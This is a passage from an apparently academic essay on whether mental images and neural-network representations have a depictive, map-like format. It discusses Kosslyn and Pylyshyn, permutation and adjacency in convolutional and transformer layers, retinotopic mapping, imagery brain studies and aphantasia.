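A simple piece of mathematics lies behind the worry. Take the scene of four rows and four columns from the previous section, with a ball of brightness 9 resting on a box of brightness 5. Number the cells from 1 to 16, row by row, and move the content of cell *k* to the slot given by the remainder when 7*k* is divided by 17. Every cell gets a slot of its own, and the array becomes

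$$\begin{pmatrix}0&5&5&0\\0&0&0&0\\5&0&0&0\\5&0&9&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ball and the box seem to have come apart. But we can define a new distance between any two slots *s* and *t*:

$$d'(s,t)=d\big(\pi^{-1}(s),\,\pi^{-1}(t)\big)$$

Here π is the shuffle, π⁻¹ undoes it, and *d* is the ordinary distance in the original grid. The new distance between two slots is the ordinary distance between the cells their contents came from. The ball is now in slot 15 and the piece of box beneath it is in slot 9. They came from cells 7 and 11, so their new distance is 1 and they touch again. The new distance is a proper distance because it has the same three properties as *d*. It is symmetric, it is zero only between a slot and itself, and no detour is shorter than the direct route.

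So if the original array meets Kosslyn's distance condition, the shuffled one does too, as does each of the roughly 21 trillion ways to arrange sixteen cells. Someone who had always worked with the second arrangement could just as fairly describe the first as a shuffle of it, so it is not enough to object that rows and columns give the natural distance and that *d*′ is contrived.

The argument goes through because it considers the cells on their own. Suppose a program looks for edges by subtracting from each cell the value of the cell to its right. A row that reads 0, 9, 5, 0 gives −9, 4, 5, 0, if we count a zero beyond the end. Swap the first two cells and the program returns 9, −5, 5, 0, which is not a reordering of the earlier result. To recover that result, someone would have to rewrite the program so that it fetches each cell's old neighbour from its new slot. If *f* is the old program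 and *P* the matrix that carries out the shuffle, the new program is

$$f'(z)=P\,f(P^{-1}z)$$

The program's instructions now specify the layout that *d*′ restored, as the researcher's definition already did. The cells and the operations on them may together determine a distance, even though the cells alone don't.

### Literal space, and imagery without arrays

Kosslyn came to accept the literal option for the brain. He replied that a pattern of activity in the map-like areas of visual cortex literally uses space to represent space and is more than functionally depictive. This reply doesn't help with a neural network on a computer, whose outputs don't depend on where the machine stores its activations. Even for the brain, the claim that physical position matters needs some support, because if a surgeon could move neurons around while preserving every connection and delay, the cortex would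 compute the same things as before.

Geoffrey Hinton rejected the array altogether. In *Imagery without arrays*, a commentary printed with the 1979 paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, he proposed that people imagine scenes with structural descriptions, which are networks whose nodes stand for objects or their parts and whose labelled links stand for three-dimensional spatial relations. Each object has its own frame of reference. The same outline can look like a square tilted by 45 degrees or an upright diamond, depending on which axes the viewer assigns to it. Adding information about how each object's frame relates to the viewer's gives the description a point of view.

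Such a system can work out relations it has not stored. Suppose it has stored where a ball is relative to a box, and where the box is relative to a lamp. It chooses a viewpoint for the box, uses the stored relations to calculate where the ball and lamp lie from that viewpoint, and compares their positions. A program would need the same viewer-centred positions to fill in a two-dimensional array, so Hinton considers the array redundant. He can also explain why people zoom in on small details of an image. If the stored positions contain small errors, the difference between two nearly equal positions will be unreliable, and enlarging the imagined object makes the difference bigger.

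Hinton argues against arrays by asking readers to imagine two equilateral triangles of equal size, one upright and the other upside down with its tip on the middle of the first one's base. People often find the central diamond but miss two larger parallelograms, which are much easier to see in a drawing. This pattern is expected if the mental image is a description of two triangles, but odd if it is an unsegmented array. The result is weaker evidence against arrays in general, because an array could carry labels that group its cells.

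Hinton also suggested an improvement to his opponents Kosslyn and Shwartz. Their program moved the points of an image one after another, and it used small steps only because a large step would leave a noticeable gap. Hinton wrote that they would have done better to make each cell a processor that can communicate only with its neighbours, although he thought this scheme had problems of its own. The connections between cells would then force an image to move in small steps, without a separate rule.

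### Relations that the operations use

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo turn the idea that processing fixes format into a general theory. They identify a format with a computational profile, made up of inner constraints on each vehicle and outer constraints between vehicles. They compare vehicles to the moving parts of an action figure, where an inner constraint might let an arm stop only at certain angles and an outer constraint might make one leg move whenever the other does. These constraints determine which transformations are available and how many steps a task takes. A format can therefore help explain why a system is fast at one task and slow at another, which is the kind of explanation Pylyshyn and Sterelny found missing.

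The theory doesn't treat every such format as spatial. For place cells, the outer constraints are probabilities that activity in one cell goes with activity in others. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo think it misleading to call this format a map, partly because the same cells also seem to be used in tasks involving abstract relations between concepts. On their account, a system can have a real neighbour structure that isn't about space, and what the structure is about is a question of content.

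In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies a similar idea to neural networks. Mallory argues that a dimension along which a medium can vary belongs to the format only if the operations on the medium are sensitive to it. A relation between two representations represents a relation between the things they stand for only if some operation exploits it. Attention heads, the units of a transformer that compare tokens, exploit relations between vectors by calculating how well each pair matches. Mallory contrasts them with recurrent networks, which compress their input into a single running vector and have no operation that compares the items. By this standard, an array's row and column numbers are only features of the medium until something in the network depends on them.

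Pylyshyn could answer that a machine might be built to go through a list of sentences in order, which would make the list a space too. Both accounts can accept this. If operations fix the neighbour structure, we would expect sentences and matrices to be able to implement the same one. His complaint has more force against theories of human imagery, because the theorist can't inspect the program and may choose rules to fit the reaction times. In a network, anyone can read the operations from the code. The designers chose those operations, but they are properties of the network itself rather than a theorist's assumptions about it.

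### Adjacency in a convolution

A convolutional layer depends on the addresses of its cells. With a filter of three rows by three columns that moves one cell at a time, each output cell receives values from the cell at the same address and the eight around it. No choice of weights will let it read a cell five columns away. Information from that cell has to pass through intermediate positions, at most one row and one column per layer. This gives a distance that doesn't refer to the scene:

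$$d_V(a,b)=\max\big(|i_a-i_b|,\;|j_a-j_b|\big)$$

where *i* and *j* are the row and column of a cell. The distance is the smallest number of layers after which a change at one address can affect the other. For cells two rows and five columns apart, it is five.

The number of layers influence needs to get from one cell to another only roughly matches the distance between them in the image. Two cells three rows and three columns apart are about 4.2 units apart in a straight line, and influence crosses that gap in three layers. It needs four layers to reach a cell four columns away in the same row, which is slightly closer. Still, influence can travel only so far per layer and must pass through the places in between, much as it would in Hinton's array of processors. This is the kind of constraint that Pylyshyn said a matrix lacks.

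The constraint comes from the filter's size, so an identical array can lack it. A filter of one row by one column treats each cell separately, and shuffling the cells merely shuffles its output. A fully connected layer, in which every output can depend on every input, has no built-in adjacency either. Such a layer multiplies the pixels *x*, written as a single column, by a matrix of weights *W*. If someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, the layer can compensate by reordering the columns of *W*:

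$$(WP^{-1})(Px)=Wx$$

Since training usually starts from random weights with no preferred order, we expect such a network to learn from the shuffled images as well as from the originals. A convolutional network can't adapt in this way, because its filters would still combine whichever cells ended up next to each other.

### Self-attention without positions

Self-attention has no built-in adjacency, and its formula shows why. Let *X* be a matrix with one row for each patch token. Self-attention computes

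$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)=A\,XW_V,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and *d* is the length of the vectors that the model compares. The expression in brackets is a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and *A* is the resulting table.

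Now shuffle the tokens, so that *PX* replaces *X*. The rows and columns of the score table both change places in the same way. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum for its row, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the table of weights becomes $PAP^{\top}$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=PAP^{\top}\,PXW_V=PA\,XW_V=P\cdot\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

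Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. The other parts of a standard vision transformer layer apply the same function to every token separately, so a stack of layers has the property too. If the model then averages its tokens, the result doesn't depend on their order. Suppose one patch shows a ball and the patch below it shows a box. Without a position signal, swapping the two patches would leave the pooled embedding unchanged apart from rounding, so the embedding couldn't be used to determine which was on top.

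Adjacency between patches therefore has to come from the position signal. (Many language models also prevent tokens from attending to later ones, which gives them some information about order.) Suppose the model adds a position vector $e_i$ to the content vector $x_i$ of each token. Writing *M* for $W_QW_K^{\top}$, and leaving out the division by √*d* and any rescaling of the vectors, the score between tokens *i* and *j* in the first layer is

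$$x_iMx_j^{\top}+x_iMe_j^{\top}+e_iMx_j^{\top}+e_iMe_j^{\top}$$

The last term depends only on the two slots. If training makes it large for slots that are neighbours in the image, tokens will tend to attend to their neighbours whatever the image shows. Learned position vectors start without this preference, while two-dimensional rotary embeddings build in some of the spatial structure.

Even with a position signal, a token can receive information from any other token in one layer. Counting steps can measure distance in a convolutional network, but here it gives the same distance for every pair. Pylyshyn saw the same freedom of access in the matrix. The position signal marks where a token belongs but doesn't force information through the places in between, so any graded distance has to come from how strongly tokens attend to one another or how similar their position vectors are.

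In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that the transformer architecture of language models supports at best linear formats, and that human linguistic abilities need richer ones. The argument relies mainly on invariants of the transformer's computation. A similar argument about images would have to treat the position signal as part of the architecture, since the same attention layers can receive positions along a line or on a grid.

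### Whether learned adjacency is intrinsic

Adjacency that a network learns from data doesn't fit neatly into Pylyshyn's contrast between intrinsic and stipulated constraints. It isn't stipulated, because a researcher who says that a network treats two slots as neighbours can be wrong. It is less clear whether it is intrinsic. Pylyshyn counts a property as part of a system's architecture if changes in what the system knows or wants don't directly alter it. Learned adjacency seems to pass this test, because the trained weights and position vectors of an ordinary vision transformer don't change from image to image.

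Pylyshyn's example of the box that emits Morse code suggests that which slots a transformer treats as neighbours depends on its training images rather than its architecture. The box would produce different patterns, without any rewiring, if English had different spelling rules. Similarly, a transformer trained on images whose patches had all been shuffled in the same way would learn to treat different slots as neighbours, without any change to its code.

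The two answers concern different systems. Adjacency is something the untrained design has to learn about images, but it is part of how the trained network works, because changing it means changing the weights, and the box needed no such change. The trained network is the relevant system for asking how a finished model represents a picture. Pylyshyn allows that repeating an action can alter a person's architecture, which is similar to what training does. But if adjacency is part of how the trained network works, it should hold across images. If tokens attend to their neighbours only when both show parts of the same object, the pattern may reflect what the network has learned about objects rather than a structure that its grid has for every scene.

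### Physical grids and spatial experience

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that identifies an experience with the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system, makes physical connections essential. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) apply it to the feeling that the visual field is extended. They describe the field as made of "spots" of every size. Where spots overlap, their intersections and unions are also spots, and larger spots include smaller ones. The question is what kind of physical system has parts related in the same way.

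Haun and Tononi's main example is a line of eight on-off units, each with a strong connection to itself and weak connections to its immediate neighbours. They tested all 255 groups of units for causes and effects within the system that were more than those of independent parts. With every unit off, 133 groups qualified, and 81 of these had the required overlap and inclusion relations with both larger and smaller groups. A scrambled network with the same number of units and connections had 153 qualifying groups, but none had the full set of relations. Haun and Tononi argue that, for the system itself, the order of the units has to come from these causal relations, whereas an observer can see in a diagram which units are adjacent.

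They say that a neural state without its causal context is as meaningless as an array of 0s and 1s in a computer chip. They also deny that a program would experience space merely because it reproduced all of our spatial behaviour. By this standard, the neighbour structure of a convolution in software isn't enough, because the physical parts that store its cells need not be connected as a grid.

Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, illustrate the difference with two simulated networks that turn an eye towards a dot. Both have seven receptors, a middle layer of seven units and four units that act as muscles. Neighbouring middle units are connected to each other in the "grid" but not in the "map". Both networks usually centre the dot within 50 time steps, and their input-output behaviour is almost identical. The grid forms one causal structure, with 79 qualifying groups, while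 the middle layer of the map consists of seven separate units. Grasso and colleagues then imagine scrambling the connections from the receptors and changing those to the muscles to compensate. Behaviour would hardly change, but the theory predicts that in a grid, a dot moving steadily across the retina would be experienced as jumping from place to place, because experienced distance depends on the connections within the grid rather than the order of its inputs.

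This is a claim about experience. Grasso and colleagues accept that both networks represent the dot's position, so a functional account of format and their theory of consciousness could both be right. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart et al., 2026) describes a test of the theory's predictions about people at the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. Less visual cortex corresponds to this region, so on one reading of the theory, there should seem to be less space there. Earlier studies found little or no distortion, but their stimuli could touch the edges of the blind spot, where the brain fills in what is missing. In the new experiments, the stimuli avoid those edges, and participants judge distances, areas and curved motion, with 32 people in each experiment. Two rival theories,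 which hold that the brain relies on an internal model of the world, predict little or no distortion, and one of them also predicts less precise judgements.

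## Tests of depictive format in the visual cortex

Kosslyn's literal claim was that activity in the visual cortex uses space to represent space. Researchers can test this because neurons, unlike the entries of an array in software, have physical positions, and many visual areas preserve the layout of what the eye sees. Most of the tests concern mental imagery rather than vision. When someone looks at a picture, the eye's optics and wiring impose a layout, and at least some of it probably survives in the first cortical areas. The eyes supply no layout for an image formed with them closed, so any picture-like pattern would have to come from the brain itself.

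### How researchers measure a retinotopic map

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. In *Spiking the Mind*, Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026) put the average receptive field in the primary visual cortex (V1, also called area 17) at about one degree, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. In the inferior temporal lobe, where neurons respond to complex things such as faces, receptive fields average about 30 degrees. In a retinotopic map, neurons with neighbouring receptive fields lie side by side.

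The most vivid demonstration is a 1982 experiment on macaques by Tootell and colleagues, which Pylyshyn describes. The monkeys stared at the centre of a pattern of flashing lights and received an injection of a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb. The researchers then killed the animals and recorded where the sugar had gone. The pattern of lights was visible in V1.

In people, researchers use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A participant looks at a fixed point while a flickering checkerboard wedge sweeps around it like the hand of a clock. Each voxel's response peaks once per turn, a few seconds after the wedge crosses its part of the visual field. If a turn takes *T* seconds and the blood response lags by *h* seconds, a peak at time *t* means that the voxel responds most to an angle of 360° × (*t* − *h*)/*T* from where the wedge started.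 With a turn of 36 seconds and a lag of 5, a peak at 14 seconds means 90 degrees. Researchers use an expanding ring in the same way to find the distance from the centre of gaze at which the voxel responds most.

Researchers can also fit a model of each voxel's receptive field. They assume that it has a centre $(x_v, y_v)$ and a width $\sigma_v$, and that the voxel's response is

$$r_v(t)=\beta\sum_{x,y}s(x,y,t)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_v)^2+(y-y_v)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)$$

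where *s* is 1 wherever the stimulus covers the screen at time *t* and 0 elsewhere, and β scales the result. After blurring the prediction to allow for the slow blood response, they look for the centre and width that fit the data best. The fitted centres are a measurement of the assignment ρ in Kosslyn's conditions, since they give the region that each part responds to. Distance along the folded surface of the cortex provides a measure that doesn't depend on the assignment.

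By that measure, V1 preserves distances only roughly, because it gives far more tissue to the centre of gaze than to the edges. According to a standard estimate by Horton and Hoyt (1991), one degree of the visual field at *E* degrees from the centre takes up 17.3/(*E* + 0.75) millimetres of V1. Adding this up from the centre outwards, a place at *E* degrees lies

$$D(E)=17.3\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{E}{0.75}\right)$$

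millimetres from the point that represents the centre. The first degree takes up nearly 15 millimetres, while the five degrees between 10 and 15 take up less than 7. V1 therefore breaks the order of distances for widely separated pairs, as a fisheye photograph does. It is also in two pieces, because each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field. Two dots on either side of a vertical line through the centre of gaze may almost touch in the scene and yet activate different hemispheres. Nerve fibres join the two halves of the map along that line, so a distance based on connections could keep the dots close together, but a ruler would not.

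### Imagined size

The first tests on imagery used PET, which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer. In 1993, Kosslyn and colleagues argued that if imagery activated topographically mapped areas, this would be good evidence that imagery involves depictive representations. In one of their experiments, 16 people closed their eyes, pictured letters as small or as large as they could, and made judgements such as whether a letter had any curved lines. The small and large images produced extra blood flow at different places in area 17, about 20 millimetres apart. The large images activated the place further forward, towards the part of the map that represents the edges of the visual field.

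Other laboratories found no activity in area 17 during imagery, and *Mental Images and the Brain* (Kosslyn, 2005) describes an attempt to explain why. Roland and Gulyás had compared imagery with a resting baseline in which people closed their eyes and visualised blackness. If this also activated area 17, subtracting the baseline would remove the effect of imagery. In a 1995 study, Kosslyn's group used both this baseline and one in which people listened to words like those in the imagery task. Participants memorised line drawings of objects, pictured them at the size of a square 0.25, 4 or 16 degrees across, and answered questions about them, such as whether the right side was higher than the left. Imagery increased blood flow in area 17 compared with listening, at locations that matched the three sizes. It produced no increase compared with rest, and area 17 was more active during rest than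 during listening.

Pylyshyn objected that the larger images activated an area further forward in the brain, not a larger one. Picture theorists say that people notice details faster in a large image because details are easier to discern on a large display. That explanation requires a large image to take up more cortex, since moving the activity forward wouldn't make details easier to see.

The layout of V1 weakens part of this objection. If the scale of the map is the same in every direction, the outline of a circle with a radius of *R* degrees, centred on the point of gaze, produces a trace about 2π*R* × 17.3/(*R* + 0.75) millimetres long. When the circle grows from 4 to 16 degrees across, the trace moves forward by 20 millimetres but becomes only about a quarter longer. In a display with the proportions of V1, the activity would therefore mainly change location when a line drawing was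 enlarged, as it did in the scans.

But accepting this defence means giving up much of the explanation that Pylyshyn was attacking. If enlarging a drawing barely enlarges its trace, then outside the central few degrees the size of the trace can't explain why people find details faster in larger images. The scans are also compatible with a much simpler code, in which separate groups of cells for "small", "medium" and "large" produce activity in three places without depicting anything.

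### Patterns of activity

A better test is whether activity follows the shape and position of an imagined object. Slotnick, Thompson and Kosslyn (2005) adapted the mapping procedure to do this. Participants watched rotating checkerboard wedges, then saw only the outer arcs of the wedges and imagined the rest. Attending to a place also changes activity in the matching part of the map, so in control conditions they saw the same arcs and paid attention without imagining anything. The maps from imagery resembled those from perception, and the effect of imagery was greater than that of attention alone.

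Pylyshyn had already argued that when people project images onto a scene they can see, the scene supplies the spatial properties, because people can pick out places in it and think of the imagined object as being there. The visible arcs could have done this. But that would only explain where the participants directed their attention, and the comparison with the attention conditions suggests that imagery added something beyond attention.

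Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, describes similar results from Klein and colleagues. Imagining a horizontal bow tie raised activity along the part of the map that represents the horizontal midline of the visual field, and imagining a vertical one raised activity along the part that represents the vertical midline. Other groups found retinotopic patterns for imagined dominoes and letters. These results are harder to explain with separate cells for each size, because a bow tie has parts in different places and the activity reflects how those parts are arranged.

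Many later studies used decoding, in which researchers train a probe, or decoder, on patterns of activity across voxels. In the version Dijkstra describes, they train it on activity recorded while people look at stimuli and test it on activity recorded while the same people imagine them. Decoders trained on perception have also worked on imagery in early visual cortex for gratings, letters, objects and shapes. Albers and colleagues also found that imagery shares patterns there with visual working memory, in which people keep in mind something they have just seen.

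Decoder transfer between seen and imagined gratings is evidence that the brain uses similar codes for seeing and imagining, but it does little to show whether those codes are depictive. A linear decoder doesn't use the voxels' positions, so it would perform just as well if they were shuffled in the same way in the training and test data. Gratings are also a poor test of layout, because a grating can fill the same region at any orientation.

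Kwak and Curtis (2022), in *Unveiling the abstract format of mnemonic representations*, used the position of each voxel's receptive field instead. People remembered either the tilt of a grating or the direction in which a cloud of dots had moved. The researchers projected the activity of each voxel back onto its part of the visual field, roughly as

$$I(x,y)=\sum_v a_v\,g_v(x,y)$$

where $a_v$ is the voxel's activity and $g_v$ its fitted receptive field. In both cases, the result looked like a line at the remembered angle. This is good evidence for a spatial format, since nothing in the calculation would produce a line from activity at unrelated places. The line wasn't a picture of the original stimulus, however, as the moving dots contained no line. Memory seems to have replaced the stimulus with a simple diagram of what people needed to remember.

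Encoding models work in the opposite direction and predict activity from the image. Naselaris and colleagues described works of art as combinations of Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes with a particular position, orientation and width. For each voxel they estimated weights $w_{vk}$ while people looked at images, so that the predicted response to an image *I* was

$$\hat r_v(I)=\sum_k w_{vk}\,\phi_k(I)$$

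where $\phi_k(I)$ is the strength of wavelet *k* in the image. They could then work out which artwork a person was imagining by comparing the activity with the pattern that the model predicted for each one. Huang, Pollick and colleagues, in *Gabor and Non-Gabor Neural Representations Are Shared*, fitted models to both perception and imagery, some using Gabor features and some using patterns of voxel activity. They concluded that both kinds of representation are common to the two.

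Every wavelet in an encoding model has a position, so the model can test for layout in a way that a decoder for tilt can't. But identifying a painting from a set of candidates may require only a few coarse features, such as whether the upper half has mostly vertical edges. A more convincing test would be to predict the activity for a new arrangement of familiar parts, with every candidate containing the same parts in different places.

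The participants must also be able to put their images where the experimenter asks. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range* (2026) notes that many experiments assume this, although some people may be able to visualise things but not place them at a location in front of them. An experiment could fail to find a retinotopic pattern in these people even if their imagery has a spatial layout of its own.

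### Disruption and brain damage

Kosslyn and Ochsner acknowledge in *In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* that activity in area 17 might be a by-product of imagery, spreading from other areas that produce it. One piece of evidence against this is that, among the 16 people who pictured letters, those with less blood flow in area 17 took longer to evaluate their images. Kosslyn reports a correlation of −0.65, which is strong for a small group but doesn't establish which caused which.

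Magnetic stimulation gives more direct evidence. In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999) applied repeated magnetic pulses to the back of participants' heads to disrupt the visual cortex, then asked them to compare sets of stripes, for example by length. Participants did worse than after sham stimulation, by a similar amount whether they remembered the stripes or could see them. So the region probably contributes to both tasks. The experiment doesn't test for a map, because stimulating the whole region would also disrupt a list of stripe lengths if the brain stored one there.

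A patient studied by Farah, Soso and Dasheiff in 1992 provided a more specific test. Surgeons had removed one of her occipital lobes, which contain the early visual areas. Both before and after the operation, the researchers estimated the largest image she could form, using a method that Kosslyn had introduced in 1978. The person imagines approaching an object until it no longer fits in the image and then estimates its distance. An object of width *w* at distance *d* covers an angle of

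$$\theta=2\arctan\!\left(\frac{w}{2d}\right)$$

If a horse 2.4 metres long overflowed the image at a distance of 4 metres, the image would be 33 degrees wide, compared with 17 degrees if the horse overflowed it at 8 metres. After surgery, the patient's images were about half as wide as before but just as tall. This pattern is expected from the retinotopic map, because each hemisphere represents half the width of the visual field and its full height.

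Pylyshyn replied that the patient had lived with her narrowed vision for nearly a year before the researchers retested her imagery, so she would have learned how things now looked to her. When they asked her to imagine approaching a horse, she might have tried to reproduce that experience even if her imagery was undamaged. The objection is plausible and hard to rule out with any patient who knows about the loss. Testing people soon after surgery would help. Kosslyn mentions unpublished results from a series of patients in which damage to area 17 disrupted sharp images in the affected part of the visual field, but these results alone don't answer Pylyshyn's objection.

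Other patients keep their imagery after losing much of their sight. Pylyshyn cites several with cortical blindness, which results from damage to the visual cortex, and notes that blind people show nearly all the usual behavioural effects of imagery. Spagna, Heidenry and colleagues (2023), in *Visual mental imagery*, describe a stroke patient with intact mental imagery who had lost the right half of the visual field, could write but not read, and had trouble naming colours. They report that imagery deficits typically follow damage to the left inferior temporal lobe rather than to early visual cortex. Liu (2026), in *Neural model of conscious mental imagery*, quotes the conclusion that occipital damage is "neither necessary nor sufficient to produce imagery deficits".

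Dijkstra suggests that patients without a working early visual cortex may still form images that lack fine detail, and says controlled experiments on these patients are needed to test this. Kosslyn and Ochsner provide some precedent for separating coarse images from detailed ones. They describe a patient with surgically disconnected hemispheres. Both hemispheres could judge whether an imagined object was taller than it was wide, but only the left could judge whether an animal's ears stuck out above its skull.

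These cases make it unlikely that all imagery depends on V1. Imagery could still be depictive, because V1 is only one of many retinotopic areas. In monkeys, about half the cortical areas involved in vision have some topographic organisation. An argument from brain damage for a descriptive format would need evidence of good spatial imagery in people who have lost all the maps that could support it.

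### The dispute over early visual cortex

In a 2003 review of more than 50 brain-imaging studies, Kosslyn and Thompson found that early visual areas tend to be active when a task requires detailed images of shape and when the scanner is sensitive, and tend not to be when the task is spatial. A 2021 meta-analysis of 27 studies by Spagna and colleagues instead linked imagery to a region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Their later review covered more than 60 experimental designs involving imagery for spatial relations, faces, colours, shapes and letters. Across these five domains, they found no consistent activity in early visual cortex, but they did find it in the left fusiform region and in frontal and parietal areas. They propose that the fusiform region is a hub linking areas specialised for particular kinds of content with areas involved in memory and meaning.

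Dijkstra argues that researchers should ask how activity relates to particular properties of an image, rather than whether early visual cortex is active. When a person looks at a tree in the wind, every movement of a leaf or of the eyes changes which neurons in this area respond. Hardly any neuron would be active throughout, even though the area plays a role in seeing the tree. Imagined objects are probably even less stable, and different people imagine them at different sizes and places. Averaging over these images could erase the signal, so a meta-analysis of activation is likely to favour higher areas, which respond to a chair in much the same way wherever it is. Dijkstra expects early visual cortex to take part when people imagine fine details.

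This explains the mixed results well, but it also lets defenders of the depictive view explain away null results. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how detailed someone's image is independently of the scans. Reports of vividness are a start. Dijkstra cites studies in which people with more vivid imagery also showed better transfer between perception and imagery in early visual cortex.

Activity might also fail to rise because imagery works by suppression. Signals from the eye travel forward through the visual areas, while imagery signals travel back from higher areas. Koenig-Robert and colleagues argue that these feedback connections mostly adjust how strongly early visual neurons fire and rarely cause firing themselves. On their hypothesis, imagery reshapes spontaneous activity in early areas, mainly by reducing activity that doesn't fit the image, while it increases firing in some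 higher areas. Scans can't settle this because they measure metabolism and blood flow, and nobody has yet recorded the firing of individual neurons in early visual cortex while a person imagined something. A pattern of suppression could still be depictive, because the activity that remains could form the shape of the imagined object.

The most interesting findings on spatial layout concern other parts of the brain. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* discusses a 2026 meta-analysis by Hawes and colleagues, which covered 46 experiments. In both hemispheres, imagery of spatial relations activated the dorsal pathway, which runs up to the parietal lobes. Imagery of objects mainly activated the left ventral pathway. The paper also discusses a study by Li and colleagues, who found that an area of parietal cortex represented imagined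 orientations more strongly than V1 did. Kosslyn's own theory includes a dorsal map in which distinct points represent the locations of parts and objects. Such a map might represent where the ball is relative to the box without depicting either of them.

### Aphantasia

People with aphantasia say they can't form mental images at will. If patterned activity in early visual cortex were enough for someone to experience an image, people with aphantasia should show no such activity when they try to imagine something.

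In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 without as they looked at patterns or tried to imagine them (group sizes from their university's account, *Mind blindness decoded*, 2025). They could decode what people were trying to imagine from V1 equally well in both groups. In the group with aphantasia, however, decoding did not transfer between perception and imagery, and the informative activity was on the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern, not on the opposite side as in vision.

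Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) replied in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that this activity shouldn't count as unconscious imagery, because it lacks the resemblance to perception that imagery usually has. In *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, the philosopher Andrea Blomkvist argues that when decoding fails to transfer between imagery and perception, the two must differ in content, format or both. A difference in content would make it hard to explain how unconscious imagery helps people with memory tasks, and a difference in format would remove the reason for calling it imagery.

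But imagery could also use the same format in a different place. A decoder trained on perception of a pattern on the right gives weight to voxels in the left hemisphere. It would fail if imagining the pattern produced a faithful map of it in the right hemisphere, even though each part of the activity still stood for part of the pattern. The shuffled array in the previous section poses the same problem. A better test of format than transfer would be to project the activity onto the visual field, as Kwak and Curtis did, and allow for a reflection between the hemispheres.

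It isn't clear whether the failure to transfer will replicate. Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, trained models on brain activity from viewing objects and applied them to activity from people with aphantasia trying to imagine objects. The models identified the imagined categories better than chance, and almost as well as in other people. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, scanned four people, three of them with aphantasia, and in every case could decode the orientation of gratings they saw, remembered or imagined. But *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a study by Cabbai and colleagues in which decoding from V1 worked when people with aphantasia heard a sound such as a cat meowing, but was at chance when they deliberately tried to imagine something. The first two studies were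 reported in conference abstracts, and all these studies used different tasks, so the disagreements may have several causes.

The participants may also differ from one another. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, proposes that aphantasia is a label for a range of imagery deficits, and that people who lack images of objects may still have spatial imagery. If so, a person who can't picture a ball and a box might still represent their positions in a spatial format.

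Together, the decoding results are good evidence that patterned activity in early visual cortex isn't enough for a conscious image. Dijkstra allows for this and suggests that the activity might have to connect with frontal and parietal areas before a person becomes aware of it. A representation could therefore meet all of Kosslyn's conditions for depictive format without anyone experiencing it.

### From involvement to format

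Pylyshyn's broadest objection is that showing where in the brain imagery happens does not show what format it uses. The visual system could take part in both seeing and imagining without producing depictions in either case. A representation could also be spread out in an orderly way without being a picture, just as symbols in a computer's memory are orderly but do not form a picture.

Kosslyn answers that the early visual areas are different because they are known to preserve layout during perception. He also proposes a process that could use this layout, an "attention window" that selects one region of the map and sends its contents to other areas. He accepts that the map's contents are partly symbolic, even though its layout is depictive. Following the philosopher Michael Tye, he compares the map to a pegboard on which each place holds symbolic codes for properties such as colour and brightness.

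A two-dimensional map may still not be enough to explain what people can do with mental images. Pylyshyn points out that people imagine scenes in depth and rotate objects in depth as easily as in the plane of the picture, but deeper layers of the cortex don't represent more distant parts of the scene. Mental images also behave differently from patterns on the retina. The afterimage of a bright light seems larger when you look at a wall farther away, but an object imagined against the wall doesn't. Both points count against the idea that the map in V1 is the whole mental image, but it could still be one component that other processes interpret.

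The retinotopic map could also exist because it shortens wiring, so it isn't proof of depiction by itself. Neurons that exchange many signals can use shorter fibres if they are close together, which saves space and energy. Neurons that detect edges need input from neighbouring places, so we would expect a retinotopic map to develop even if no process ever read distances from it. But this explanation assumes that the brain combines information from neighbouring places more often than from distant ones, which is a way of using adjacency. A functional account depends on the pattern of connections, and the physical map is evidence of that pattern. Mapping can't show whether later areas use the map to work out larger spatial relations, such as the gap between a ball and the edge of a box.

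The philosopher Marco Facchin raises a more general problem in *Neural representations unobserved* (2024) about structural representations, which are states whose structure resembles that of what they represent, as a map's does. Some philosophers want cognitive neuroscience to explain behaviour by describing physical mechanisms, and they count structural representations as parts of these mechanisms. Facchin argues that researchers should then be able to observe these representations in neural activity, but that no recordings at any scale have revealed them. He concludes that these philosophers must give up either representations or their commitment to mechanisms.

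Whether the retinotopic map is the obvious counterexample it appears to be depends on what counts as observing a structural representation. A scan can show that activity resembles a stimulus, but not that the brain relies on the resemblance. A defender of the counterexample could reply that scientists often establish what a part does by interfering with it, as they did with the heart's valves, and that representations are no different. This seems right, but the evidence would then have to come mostly from disruption experiments, and so far only a few of them have tested whether the brain uses the layout of its maps.

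### What the same tests would require in a network

A researcher studying a neural network can record every activation exactly, so the problems with baselines and blood flow disappear. The researcher would still have to estimate the region of the image to which each unit, token or direction responds, because row and column numbers in the code are only a hypothesis about that region. As with voxels, this would involve showing the network small stimuli at many positions.

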